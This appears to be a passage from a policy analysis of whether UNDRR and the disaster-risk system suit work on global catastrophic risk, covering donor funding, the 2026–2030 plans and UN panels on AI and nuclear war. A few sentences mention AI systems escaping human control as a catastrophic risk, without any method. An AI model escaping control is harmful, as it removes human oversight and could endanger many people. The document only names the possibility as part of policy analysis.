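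UNDRR's projects elsewhere were even smaller. In Côte d'Ivoire, it trained officials from seven African countries to use a new national assessment of flood risk. In Yemen, it studied how water reached seven camps for displaced people, and workers then reduced the danger at two of them, which held more than 5,200 people. It was also working with partners in five Nile Basin countries on flood and drought warnings. That project comes closer to the problem of a disaster no single government can manage.

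Some of the skills would carry over. Someone who has learned to trace a flood's effects through drains, clinics and food markets could use much the same method for a worldwide crop failure.

The web edition of the 2025 report has 12 headline figures, on topics including national strategies, training, early warning and the number of people living in cities that have joined a UNDRR scheme. They show that UNDRR helped 77 countries with early warning, more than double its target. None of the 12 concerns global catastrophes or dangerous technology, and none shows whether four new countries started work on cascading risk as planned. The full set of indicators is in an annex.

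The web edition presents AI as a skill to learn. UNDRR ran an online course on using AI in disaster work, which drew 1,852 people from 151 countries and territories. It also worked with NASA and one of its own regional scientific advisory groups to produce a report on technology for disaster risk reduction. The web edition contains no warning about AI beyond a note that it is changing how people find information online, which makes UNDRR's website statistics harder to interpret.

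### The plans for 2026 to 2030

UNDRR's current Strategic Framework runs from 2026 to 2030, the last five years of the Sendai agreement. In an online summary, UNDRR names four areas of focus: knowledge of risk, locally led work, finance, and readiness for recovery. Climate action, gaps in governance, and technology are themes in all four.

The summary describes technology in consistently hopeful terms. UNDRR wants an "AI-enabled risk information ecosystem", meaning shared data that AI tools can search and analyse, and plans to help countries that lack access to new technology. The only possible harm the summary mentions is that innovation might increase inequality. This is a reasonable concern for an office that works mostly with poorer countries, but the summary leaves out the dangers raised in the 2023 warnings, such as engineered germs and AI systems that escape control.

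Recovery seems more promising, because the survivors of a global catastrophe would have to rebuild. Governments that had worked out in advance who would restore power, seed supplies and public order would be better placed after either a nuclear war or an earthquake. But UNDRR's stated aim is to enable others to deliver "timely post-disaster support", and after a global catastrophe there might be nobody able to deliver it.

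The summary does not mention catastrophic or existential risk, although its promise to address the "full spectrum of hazards" is broad enough to include them. UNDRR has written a separate results framework, with measurable outcomes under four objectives that mirror the priorities of the Sendai Framework. It could include an indicator on extreme risk, but nothing in the summary suggests that it does, so this too is best recorded as not shown.

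Much the same applies to the work programme for 2026–27, the first under the new framework. UNDRR describes it in general terms, as concrete actions that serve the people most at risk and take account of many hazards. *Unifying climate and disaster risk management*, by the academics Hawkins and Fearnley, gives a better idea of its priorities. It compares the programme with a UN programme on climate adaptation and counts 63 references to climate. Hawkins and Fearnley welcomed this but worried that it might duplicate work in other parts of the UN. UNDRR will report its first results under the new plans in its next annual report.

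Governments had a chance to ask for changes on 21 May 2025, when a committee of member states that reviews the UN's plans, but not its spending, considered UNDRR's proposed work for 2026. The United Nations' *Draft report* (2025) on the meeting records three comments specifically about the office. One delegation wanted local people to manage and understand data on the risks they face. Another praised UNDRR's conferences and offered closer cooperation. A third asked how the office ensured it kept to "practical, cost-effective solutions" and did not become a platform for political agendas.

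Nobody is recorded as asking about catastrophes. Judging by the third comment, some governments might object if UNDRR proposed a programme on nuclear winter or the control of AI, because both subjects are political and it is hard to show that work on either is cost-effective when neither disaster has ever happened.

### How donors choose the work

UNDRR received 49.4 million dollars in 2025 and says that 99.9 per cent of its funding is voluntary. Donors earmarked 35.0 million for particular purposes. UNDRR could decide how to use the other 14.4 million, or 29 per cent of the total.

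| Donor, 2025 | Earmarked (million dollars) | Flexible (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 5.7 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 4.8 | 0 |
| CREWS, a fund for climate risk and early warning | 4.5 | 0 |
| European Union | 4.3 | 0 |
| Japan | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Sweden | 0 | 3.6 |
| Norway | 0 | 3.1 |
| 20 others | 10.9 | 2.4 |

Donors can use earmarked money to have UNDRR work on subjects that interest them. The Dutch foreign ministry funds the five-year Nile project. The German foreign office pays for risk analysis in countries with humanitarian crises, which UNDRR carried out in ten such countries in 2025. UNDRR had the expertise for both, but the donors chose which subjects to fund.

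The contribution doesn't have to be large, either. The Global Disability Fund gave $200,000 in 2025, presumably for work on disability, and a trust fund for migration gave about $215,000. A donor could use a similar amount to pay for a small project on global catastrophic risk, such as an exercise in which several governments rehearse their response to a worldwide food shortage.

No donor for work on catastrophic risk is evident so far. None of the 28 donors on the 2025 list is an organisation devoted to the subject, and the Simon Institute, which paid for parts of the joint study, is not on the list. The list gives amounts but not purposes, so a government might have funded such work under a broader heading.

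UNDRR can choose how to spend its flexible funds. A director-level post costs the UN about 308,000 dollars a year, or 2 per cent of those funds, and a more junior post would cost less, so UNDRR could afford to put someone on the subject without a special grant. But the same funds also have to cover everything else that donors have not earmarked money for, including urgent requests from countries hit by disasters, and few managers would find it easy to put a hypothetical famine ahead of those requests.

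Sweden, Switzerland, Norway and Japan gave 83 per cent of UNDRR's flexible money. UNDRR consults its donors regularly at meetings in Geneva and New York, so these four probably have some influence even over funds they haven't earmarked. If two or three of them said they wanted work on global catastrophes, the office would have the means and a good reason to begin.

### What the cuts have changed

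UNDRR gets very little from the UN's regular budget, to which all member states must contribute. The United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) show 1.64 million dollars for the office in 2025. Of this, 1.31 million was a grant to the UN Development Programme for its own disaster work. The remaining 328,000 covered one director-level post and minor running costs.

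The 328,000 is about 0.7 per cent of the 49.4 million from donors, which would put the voluntary share nearer 99.3 per cent than 99.9. On either figure, the states that instruct UNDRR through the General Assembly collectively pay for very little of its work. A resolution asking for work on global catastrophic risk would give UNDRR a mandate, but the office would still have to find donors to fund it.

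In March 2025, Guterres launched UN80, a reform meant to make the UN cheaper and simpler in its 80th year. That September, he proposed cutting UNDRR's budget line by 15 per cent, to 1.40 million dollars in 2026. Almost all of the cut would come from the grant to the Development Programme, and the director's post would remain. OCHA, which is funded from the same section of the budget, would lose 10 of its 71 posts. The General Assembly approved a UN budget of 3.45 billion dollars at the end of December. According to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, the budget largely followed his proposals, with almost 19 per cent fewer posts across the Secretariat.

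Donors' own cuts are a greater threat to UNDRR. It received 107.4 million dollars over 2024 and 2025, which implies about 58 million in 2024 and 15 per cent less in 2025. The total was 80 per cent of the 135 million it had said it needed. Managers reduced travel, moved meetings online and shifted staff between teams to cover the most urgent work.

If every part of the programme had received 80 per cent of its planned money, the work on knowledge of systemic risk would have had about 4.4 million dollars instead of 5.6 million. Shortfalls are rarely even, because an office cannot spend money that a donor gave for early warning on something else. The losses tend to fall on work that no donor has chosen to fund, which probably includes work on global catastrophic risk. When money is short, staff who might have written another briefing note on the subject are likely to be needed elsewhere.

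The funding squeeze could help in one respect, because UNDRR is looking for new sources of money, including trusts and foundations, and several foundations already pay for research on global catastrophes. A grant from one of them could pay for an official and a few years of work, which is more than the subject appears to have now.

### The agreement between UNDRR and the ISC

UNDRR and the ISC renewed their partnership on 13 November 2025. Paola Albrito, UNDRR's director, and Peter Gluckman, the ISC's president, signed a memorandum of understanding that runs until 2035, well past the end of the Sendai Framework. UNDRR (2025) gives three priorities for the years ahead:

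- Put the Hazard Information Profiles into a form that computers can use directly, through the ISC's data committee, CODATA.
- Speed up the responsible use of new technology in disaster risk reduction.
- Strengthen the worldwide community of people who work on the science of risk.

The first is useful, but the profiles have no entry for AI and nothing about nuclear winter. The word "responsible" in the second suggests some awareness that technology can do harm, though the sentence is about using technology in disaster work. The third could easily include researchers on global catastrophe if either body invited them.

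The announcement also lists the partnership's achievements, including the 2021 research agenda, the hazard profiles, a briefing note on systemic risk and a report on how people perceive global risks. It omits *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a joint publication that was barely two years old and was the two bodies' main work on global catastrophe. An announcement cannot list everything, but the omission may mean that the two bodies are less proud of this work or do not plan to continue it.

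The announcement includes no budget or staff numbers. Agreements of this kind normally record what the parties intend to do together and leave the budget for later. The agreement is therefore not evidence that the ISC pays for work on global catastrophic risk. UNDRR says the ISC's strategic plan for 2025–2028 presents science as a driver of evidence-based policy and resilience, which is too general to show whether the ISC funds such work.

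### Was the 2021 research agenda ever funded?

The 2021 research agenda is the only place where both bodies called existential risk a key area for study, so money for the agenda could have reached the subject indirectly. In its 2024–25 work programme, UNDRR planned 5.3 million dollars for a "Risk Science Research Agenda" with nine priorities, which is almost certainly the 2021 document under a shorter name.

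UNDRR planned to use it to bring scientists together around the nine priorities, develop a common vocabulary and methods, identify gaps in knowledge, and strengthen the groups of scientists who advise its regional offices. Paying for research was at most a secondary aim. The studies would have to come from universities and national research councils, which would decide for themselves what to fund.

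UNDRR also planned the 5.3 million before it knew how much donors would give. At the average rate of 80 per cent, it would have received about 4.2 million, but its financial summary does not separate the agenda from other work. The agenda probably had some support for meetings and coordination, but there is no evidence that any of it went to existential risk.

Integrated Research on Disaster Risk (IRDR), a programme that the ISC and UNDRR co-sponsor, helped to write the 2021 agenda and is the body best placed to carry it out. In February 2026, IRDR drafted *Accelerating the Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction*, a paper on what it could do before the framework expires. The draft cites the agenda several times, in passages about understanding how risks change, the needs of disadvantaged people, and the problems of particular regions.

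IRDR calls for research on "cascading and compound risks", along with "emerging risks, and extreme hazards". The last two phrases are the closest it comes to global catastrophe. It defines neither, and "extreme hazards" could mean anything from very strong hurricanes to supervolcanoes. It proposes funds for new ideas on early warning and on emerging risks "accounting for demographic changes", which suggests ageing and growing populations more than runaway technology. It presents AI as a way to make predictions and analyse risk quickly.

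The draft has no budget of its own, and much of it is about the lack of money. IRDR, the research programme of the agenda's sponsors, complains of chronic underfunding and asks governments to include disaster risk in their research programmes and calls for proposals. Five years after the agenda came out, IRDR was still asking funders to take up disaster risk as a whole, of which existential risk is a very small part.

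IRDR returned to these themes in a September statement, in a year when disasters had cost more than 112 billion dollars by the end of June. According to its own summary (IRDR 2026), it called for better early warning, money released before disasters strike, stronger links between scientists and officials, and the use of AI, drones and digital twins (computer models of real places or systems). In October, one of IRDR's centres planned a public seminar on how to classify compound and cascading hazards, what harm they do and what causes them. The seminar could also cover how a regional disaster becomes a worldwide one, but that was not among the announced subjects.

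The February draft also proposes that IRDR track its members' output, including publications, data and effects on policy, and publish regular reports on how governments use it. If IRDR sorted that work by subject, readers could see for the first time how much of the research under the 2021 agenda deals with global catastrophes, and who paid for it.

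## Is the disaster-risk system the right home for global catastrophic risk?

The disaster-risk system is a good home for part of the subject. Disaster agencies know how to warn, shelter and feed people, and much of this would be useful after a huge eruption or a nuclear war. They have much less to offer on preventing such a war, or on how companies build AI.

The UN has not made UNDRR its main office for global catastrophic risk. Since 2024 it has assigned most of its new work on catastrophes to the Secretary-General's office and two scientific panels, one on AI and one on the effects of nuclear war. UNDRR supported one of these projects, and the ISC has no evident formal role in any of them.

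### The case for

Supporters of a role for UNDRR argue that the Sendai Framework already covers large-scale and man-made disasters, so governments could start without negotiating anything new. Stauffer made this argument at the 2023 review, according to the Simon Institute. The framework's scope entitles disaster agencies to work on catastrophes, but it doesn't show that they would do it well.

The better argument is that most countries have a disaster agency, and many of these agencies can reach people whom a foreign ministry or a science academy cannot. allAfrica's *From Japan to Rwanda, Early Warnings Are Saving Lives* (2026) describes how the Red Cross in Madagascar prepared for a cyclone in February. About 600 door-to-door visits brought warnings and help with evacuation to between 80,000 and 100,000 people. In a worldwide food crisis, a government could use the same Red Cross volunteers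 to explain rationing or find out who was going hungry. A new body for global catastrophes would need years to build anything similar.

The disaster field's focus on vulnerability also helps against many hazards at once. Grain reserves, for example, could limit famine after a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war. They would be less useful against an engineered pathogen, but would still help people stay at home during an outbreak.

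The argument about AI is different because it rests on a gap elsewhere in the UN. Duncan Cass-Beggs, a foresight specialist, said in 2023 that AI risk had no obvious home there. He did not ask disaster agencies to write the rules, and expected regulation to come first in the United States and then more widely. UNDRR could speak up about the risks, as he wanted, without new powers. But the gap has narrowed since 2023, because the UN now has a scientific panel on AI.

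### Money for frequent disasters

The most serious objection is that work on rare extremes could take money from work on disasters that kill poor people now. Much of that work remains to be done. AllAfrica reports that about one country in three still has no early warning system for multiple hazards.

Donors may also prefer to fund action ahead of expected disasters over a study of nuclear winter, because it is a more obvious way to help. In 2025, aid organisations took such action 146 times, in 54 countries, and reached 9.6 million people. Yet finance arranged in advance makes up less than 2 per cent of humanitarian funding, according to allAfrica's *UN Launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform At COP31*. The UN's new platform is meant to secure more than 3 billion dollars of this finance to protect 75 million people by 2030, or about 40 dollars per person.

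One reply is that global catastrophes may kill more people on average than the disasters UNDRR counts. UNDRR's figure of 0.79 deaths per 100,000 people a year comes to about 63,000 deaths a year in a world of 8 billion. A catastrophe that killed 800 million people would have the same average toll if it happened once in about 12,700 years, a chance of roughly 0.8 per cent per century. Many researchers in the field think the real chance is well above that.

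Average deaths are not enough to decide how to spend money, though. Warnings from forecasters and emergency services have saved lives many times, but nobody has ever tried a plan for nuclear winter. Preparing for global catastrophes might still save more lives per dollar, but any estimate would depend heavily on guesses about how well the plans would work.

A more convincing reply is that the sums are small. UNDRR could pay for a senior official with about 2 per cent of its flexible funds. Much of the money for frequent disasters doesn't go through the office anyway. Six UN agencies run the new finance platform, for example, and UNDRR is not one of them. Some of the work on catastrophic risk would also help with frequent disasters, since a government that fixes its food reserves or backup communications is safer in an ordinary drought or storm.

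The objection is therefore a strong reason not to move large sums from flood work to extinction risk, but a weak reason to oppose a small project. It does mean that UNDRR should choose measures that also help in smaller disasters, at least until someone offers new money for measures that don't.

### Weapons and AI developers

Disaster agencies, including UNDRR, have no authority over nuclear weapons or AI developers. Governments also excluded armed conflict from the official definition of a hazard.

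Supporters can fairly answer that disaster agencies have no authority over earthquakes either. The agencies save lives by reducing exposure and vulnerability, and could do the same for a nuclear winter. Most governments have no nuclear weapons and little influence over those that do. If smoke from a distant war ruined their countries' harvests, their preparations would largely determine how many people starved. Disaster planning may be the most useful thing these countries can do by themselves.

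This answer works much less well for AI. Planners know roughly what a nuclear winter would do but not what an AI system that escaped human control would do, so it is hard to say what a government should stockpile or rehearse. Disaster agencies would handle some smaller accidents, such as a faulty system cutting off a country's electricity, much as they handle any blackout. For the worst cases, Stauffer himself argued that prevention mattered more because the harm could be too severe to respond to. That is a reason to act early, but most of the people who could are at AI companies and in the governments that regulate them.

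Disease outbreaks partly fit the disaster-risk system. Health ministries and the World Health Organization are responsible for detecting them, while disaster agencies can help move supplies and keep other services running. A sensible division of work would probably be similar for most catastrophes, with specialists trying to prevent the event and disaster agencies preparing for its effects.

### A field based in a few rich countries

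The United States and Britain accounted for 64.8 per cent of the publications in the 2025 review's main search, and Africa for 1.1 per cent. An office that works mainly with poorer countries could end up promoting the priorities of richer ones. Such an agenda may raise doubts like those India expressed in 2023 about creating fear of AI.

Whether research is right does not depend on where it comes from. Smoke in the stratosphere blocks sunlight whoever models it. But people in Malawi and Massachusetts could agree on the physics and still reasonably disagree about which dangers should come first, what share of a small budget to spend on them, and what would count as recovery.

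The UN could correct some of the imbalance, because its members include nearly every country. According to the first UN Global Risk Report, 19.7 per cent of those who answered its survey were in Sub-Saharan Africa, and they were more worried about a new pandemic than respondents anywhere else. Sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America were the only regions where respondents put a global financial crisis among their ten most important risks. A survey limited to researchers who publish on extinction would probably have missed these differences.

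The correction was partial. Europe and North America supplied 46.3 per cent of the responses, while Central, Southern, Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, where more than half of humanity lives, together supplied 15.2 per cent. Surveying people in poor countries about their fears also does not necessarily give them any say over what researchers study next.

### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

A deeper criticism came from inside the field. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argued that much of the research rests on moral beliefs that most people do not share. Carla Zoe Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp was at CSER. Both thought the study of global catastrophes was vital. They objected to what they called the "techno-utopian approach", which they considered the oldest and by far the most influential school of thought in the field. It combines three beliefs:

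- Technology could give our descendants much longer and richer lives than ours, perhaps in a form that is no longer human (transhumanism).
- The best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, no matter who has it or when they live (total utilitarianism).
- In at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever is best for the very distant future (strong longtermism).

Together, these beliefs can make a tiny reduction in extinction risk seem extremely valuable. Cremer and Kemp cite an estimate, which its author thought low, that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live if humanity never leaves the Earth. On that basis, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion is worth 10 million lives on average, more than 150 years of deaths in the disasters UNDRR counts. An official who accepted this calculation might stop funding ordinary disaster protection such as flood barriers.

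These beliefs also affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom, who did most to define existential risk, counted any permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that a fair and sustainable world lasting a billion years without major technical progress would then belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt many people would agree.

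Cremer and Kemp's evidence about public opinion is fairly thin, which they acknowledge by calling for more surveys. They cite one in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. In another, 90 per cent of 760 members of a transhumanist association were men. Neither survey measured what the general public thinks about extinction. Still, it would be surprising if all three beliefs together had wide support. Cremer and Kemp add that an unpopular view may still be correct, but they argue that relying on it alone is risky when so much is uncertain.

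They also worry about misuse. If a catastrophe would destroy a nearly infinite amount of value, almost any measure to prevent it can seem justified. Officials might treat the danger as a matter of national security and demand exceptional powers, a process known as securitisation. Bostrom has considered whether worldwide surveillance might be needed to stop small groups from using some future technology to destroy civilisation. Cremer and Kemp fear that such measures could create new catastrophic risks.

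UNDRR and the ISC have avoided some of these problems. Their 2023 definition of existential risk does not mention technological maturity, and their case for action does not depend on future generations, because the deaths of 800 million living people would matter on any ordinary moral view. Their definition of a global catastrophe is still vague where it refers to "the future course of humanity", since somebody would have to decide which changes to that course were bad.

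Cremer and Kemp's argument may even favour a role for disaster specialists. They complain that the techno-utopian approach ignores what other fields have learned about assessing risk, and they cite the framework of hazard, vulnerability and exposure as a rare alternative. The paper by Liu and colleagues that introduced this framework to the field had 24 citations in 2021, against 1,046 for Bostrom's two main papers. The joint study by UNDRR and the ISC used the framework, although it was one of the field's less popular ideas.

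Their remedy is to separate the study of catastrophes from the ethics of extinction, involve a wider range of people, and give the public more say over policy. UNDRR could help with this, but its record is mixed. A few officials and two institutes did most of the early work, and governments dropped even a brief warning about AI when the decision was theirs. Supporters of work on catastrophes should expect that a more democratic process might choose to spend less on it.

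The danger of misuse also seems lower at UNDRR than in a defence ministry, because the office cannot compel anyone to do anything. National disaster laws are easier to misuse, because many let governments suspend normal rules in an emergency. Plans for a global catastrophe would need time limits and some check by parliament or the courts.

### The UN Global Risk Report

A planning unit in Guterres's office produces the report on global risks that he proposed in *Our Common Agenda*. The first edition used a 2024 survey, and the second, published on 15 September 2026, used a survey from that spring.

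To choose the risks for the first survey, researchers found over 100 candidates in more than 40 reports. A centre at the University of Denver assessed how likely each was by 2050 and how much harm it could do. More than 20 specialists from across the UN system reviewed a shorter list, and the Secretary-General's senior officials approved the final 28.

Each risk's importance score combined ratings of its likelihood and severity, both from 1 to 7. Each respondent also judged how well international institutions could identify, prevent and limit the harm from five risks chosen at random. The analysts kept 1,111 of the 1,786 responses, discarding mostly unfinished ones. Eighty-three came from governments, at most one from each.

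The survey's threshold for harm was well below a global catastrophe, and its definitions of particular risks were also mild. The entry on AI listed inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as possible effects, but not humans losing control of it. The entry on space grouped asteroids with solar storms and emphasised damage to satellites and power grids. Respondents who gave either risk a high score may therefore not have been thinking of mass death.

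The second survey drew 1,300 people from 155 countries, according to the United Nations. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *대규모 전쟁 위험, 2년 새 ‘급등’…임박도 16계단 올라 5위* (2026) gives several of the new rankings:

| Risk | Rank for importance, 2024 | Rank for importance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 1 | 1 |
| Large-scale war | 10 | 4 |
| AI and other frontier technologies | 17 | 12 |
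| Biological risks | 11 | 19 |
| New pandemic | 12 | 20 |

Some news reports confused two rankings, one of how important people considered each risk and one of how soon they expected it to do serious harm. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* put war at the top of the list and said it had climbed 16 places. That rise was in the ranking of how soon, as Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) correctly explains. In importance, war rose six places and was still behind climate change. The figures are still worrying, as 36 per cent of respondents expected a large war to harm a significant share of humanity within a year and 76 per cent within seven years.

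Small changes in opinion can also move a risk a long way up or down the ranking. In 2024 war scored 32.6 for importance and AI scored 31.0, on a scale that seems to run up to 49, yet six other risks ranked between them. The two surveys also had different respondents, which may explain part of any change.

The fall in concern about pandemics shows why UNDRR should not choose its priorities from such a survey. COVID-19 had faded from the news by 2026, but nothing suggests that a new pandemic had become less likely. According to allAfrica, the report gave a similar warning about environmental risks, which had dropped in the rankings without becoming less dangerous, and noted that problems which get less attention often lose funding too. People also forget old disasters, and there may be no one alive who has experienced a global catastrophe of the kind the field studies.

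The questions about preparedness may be more useful, because they concern institutions that the respondents often know well. The 2024 scores ranged only from 3.6 out of 7 for events in space to 4.8 for climate change. Respondents thought the institutions were better at spotting dangers than at reducing them. Xinhua reports that by 2026 AI ranked 24th of 28 for preparedness, cybersecurity 26th, and disasters from geoengineering (attempts to manipulate the climate) 27th. AI had ranked about 21st in 2024.

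In 2026, 86 per cent of respondents also thought there was too little money for reducing and preventing risk, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026). The report described natural hazards as particularly short of funds. This gives some support to people who want UNDRR to concentrate on its traditional work.

The United Nations thanks UNDRR, the UN Futures Lab, the University of Denver and an institute in Singapore for "core support" on the first edition. Clarissa Rios Rojas belonged to the group that tested the methods and drafts, and the Simon Institute and the Global Challenges Foundation took part in consultations and reviews. The acknowledgements do not name the ISC. Finland, Germany, Norway, Portugal and Singapore funded the work. It is unclear whether UNDRR helped again in 2026.

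The report does fairly well on the test for a programme. It has a responsible office, received money from five governments, and repeated its main measures after two years. In the first edition, Guterres promised a second by December 2026, and it arrived three months early. Its main weakness is that it measures opinions about catastrophes rather than readiness for them. It also comes from the office of a Secretary-General who is about to leave, so a third edition under his successor would be a better sign that the survey has become routine.

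### The Pact for the Future and the Emergency Platform

In the preamble to the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), heads of state and government wrote that they were "confronted by rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". The General Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 22 September 2024.

This is much better evidence of what governments will accept than anything in the 2023 Sendai review. The people who draft the next disaster agreement could copy the phrase, and UNDRR could quote it when a delegate asks why a disaster office works on risks to civilisation.

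However, a preamble does not require anyone to act. The United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) lists the Pact's 56 numbered actions by title. The titles cover nuclear weapons, new technology and outer space, but none mentions catastrophic or existential risk. Leaders will review progress at the start of the Assembly's 83rd session, in 2028.

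Action 54, on "complex global shocks", comes closest to global catastrophic risk. It is what remains of the Emergency Platform, the most ambitious of Guterres's ideas in this area. He set out the details in March 2023, when he complained that the world had to improvise its response to each new crisis. Under his plan, the UN would bring together governments, agencies, companies and others soon after a major shock and hold them to their promises.

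Xinhua's *UN chief proposes Emergency Platform to help tackle global shocks* reports several limits on the proposed platform. Member states would still take the decisions, and the platform would not replace the Security Council or interfere with specialised agencies. It would be "a set of protocols that could be activated when needed", as the United Nations put it in a policy brief, rather than an organisation.

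These assurances did not satisfy everyone. One critical article, *UN Secretary-General is asking for authority to call a global emergency*, raises a fear similar to Cremer and Kemp's worry about exceptional powers. It quotes the third revision of the Pact, in which governments would still have asked Guterres for "protocols for convening and operationalizing emergency platforms". That draft defined a complex global shock as an event that badly disrupts a significant share of countries and people and affects several sectors at once. Both COVID-19 and any global catastrophe would meet this definition.

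Governments removed the request before they adopted the Pact. In *Action 54(a)*, they asked the Secretary-General only to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response, within its existing authority and in consultation with governments. The work must not duplicate what other UN bodies do, and it must respect the arrangements under which OCHA coordinates humanitarian emergencies.

Guterres described the result more generously. The Irish Examiner's *UN General Assembly approves Pact for the Future* quotes him as saying that the Pact included measures for "an immediate and co-ordinated response to complex shocks", which goes well beyond an instruction to consider approaches.

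The Secretary-General's office then set up an internal task team by the end of April 2025 and, by the end of June, wrote a short paper mapping existing arrangements and setting out definitions. It planned to consult governments in the last quarter of the year. In the first Global Risk Report, Guterres also promised standard procedures for such shocks by December 2025. This was a sensible way to save part of the idea, because officials can write procedures for their own staff without much help from governments. It is unclear whether they finished on time.

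UNDRR and the ISC have no apparent role in this work, partly because the platform was meant for responding to a crisis, while UNDRR mainly works to reduce risk beforehand. Separating response from risk reduction makes less sense for a global catastrophe. If most governments were overwhelmed, the UN could convene very few people able to help, and whatever they had prepared in advance would matter more than the meeting.

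### The scientific panel on AI

The Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact, committed governments to creating an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2025) reports that a first draft of the resolution was circulating by March 2025 and that Guterres urged the Assembly to act quickly.

The General Assembly set up the panel that August, with 40 experts serving in a personal capacity. It appointed them in February 2026, over the objections of the United States. Every year, the panel must summarise research on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI. Its findings go to the global dialogue, which was due to hold its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The panel may not tell governments what to do, and its remit excludes military uses.

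The panel has a firmer mandate on AI than UNDRR has ever had, and the expertise to deal with it. Cass-Beggs could no longer say that the subject had no place in the UN. But neither the panel nor UNDRR can regulate developers, so the second part of the objection about authority applies to both. The panel's remit also leaves a gap around the combination of AI and weapons, one of the more frightening possibilities.

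Neither UNDRR nor the ISC appears to have a formal role in the panel, but UNDRR could still use the panel's conclusions. If the experts agreed on a few specific ways AI could cause a disaster, the people who maintain the hazard list would have the definitions they lacked in 2025.

### The panel on nuclear war

In December 2024 the General Assembly agreed to a proposal by Ireland and New Zealand for a new study of nuclear war, and created an independent panel of 21 scientists to carry it out. Guterres named the members in July 2025. They are to examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war locally, regionally and worldwide, from the first days to decades later, including the effects on climate, public health, farming and the world economy. Their report is due in 2027.

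France, Russia and Britain voted against the panel. The scientists can still publish, but the votes suggest that three of the countries best able to act on the findings may not welcome them.

This is the clearest example in the UN's work of governments asking for a study of a possible global catastrophe. They voted for it, defined the task and set a deadline. The study also directly addresses how a war could starve people far from the explosions, which UNDRR's entry on nuclear weapons leaves out.

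The ISC would have been a natural partner, since its predecessor ran the international study of the 1980s. Neither the ISC nor UNDRR appears to have a formal role, though individual scientists from the ISC's member academies may well contribute.

### Who could do what

| Work | Mandate | Money | Output | UNDRR or ISC role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Risk Report | Secretary-General's proposal | Five governments, first edition | Surveys in 2024 and 2026 | UNDRR supported the first |
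| Action 54, formerly the Emergency Platform | Request to "consider approaches" | Not shown | Task team and short paper, 2025 | Not shown |
| AI panel | General Assembly, 2025 | Not shown | Yearly summaries, the first due in 2026 | Not shown |
| Nuclear war panel | General Assembly, 2024 | Not shown | Report due in 2027 | Not shown |

None of these efforts is meant to help a country prepare. The Global Risk Report measures opinion, the two panels assess evidence, and Action 54 concerns how the UN would respond. If the nuclear panel concludes that a war between two distant countries could halve a third country's food supply, somebody will have to help that country work out what to store, what to plant and whom to feed first. The UN's food agencies know most about crops, while disaster agencies have planning systems and contacts with local officials.

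UNDRR could take on this part without claiming authority over weapons or AI. Its guide to national risk assessment could include a scenario in which imports stop and no outside help arrives. The panel's report is due the same year governments are expected to begin talks on the successor to the Sendai Framework, so UNDRR would have new evidence and a reason to raise the subject.
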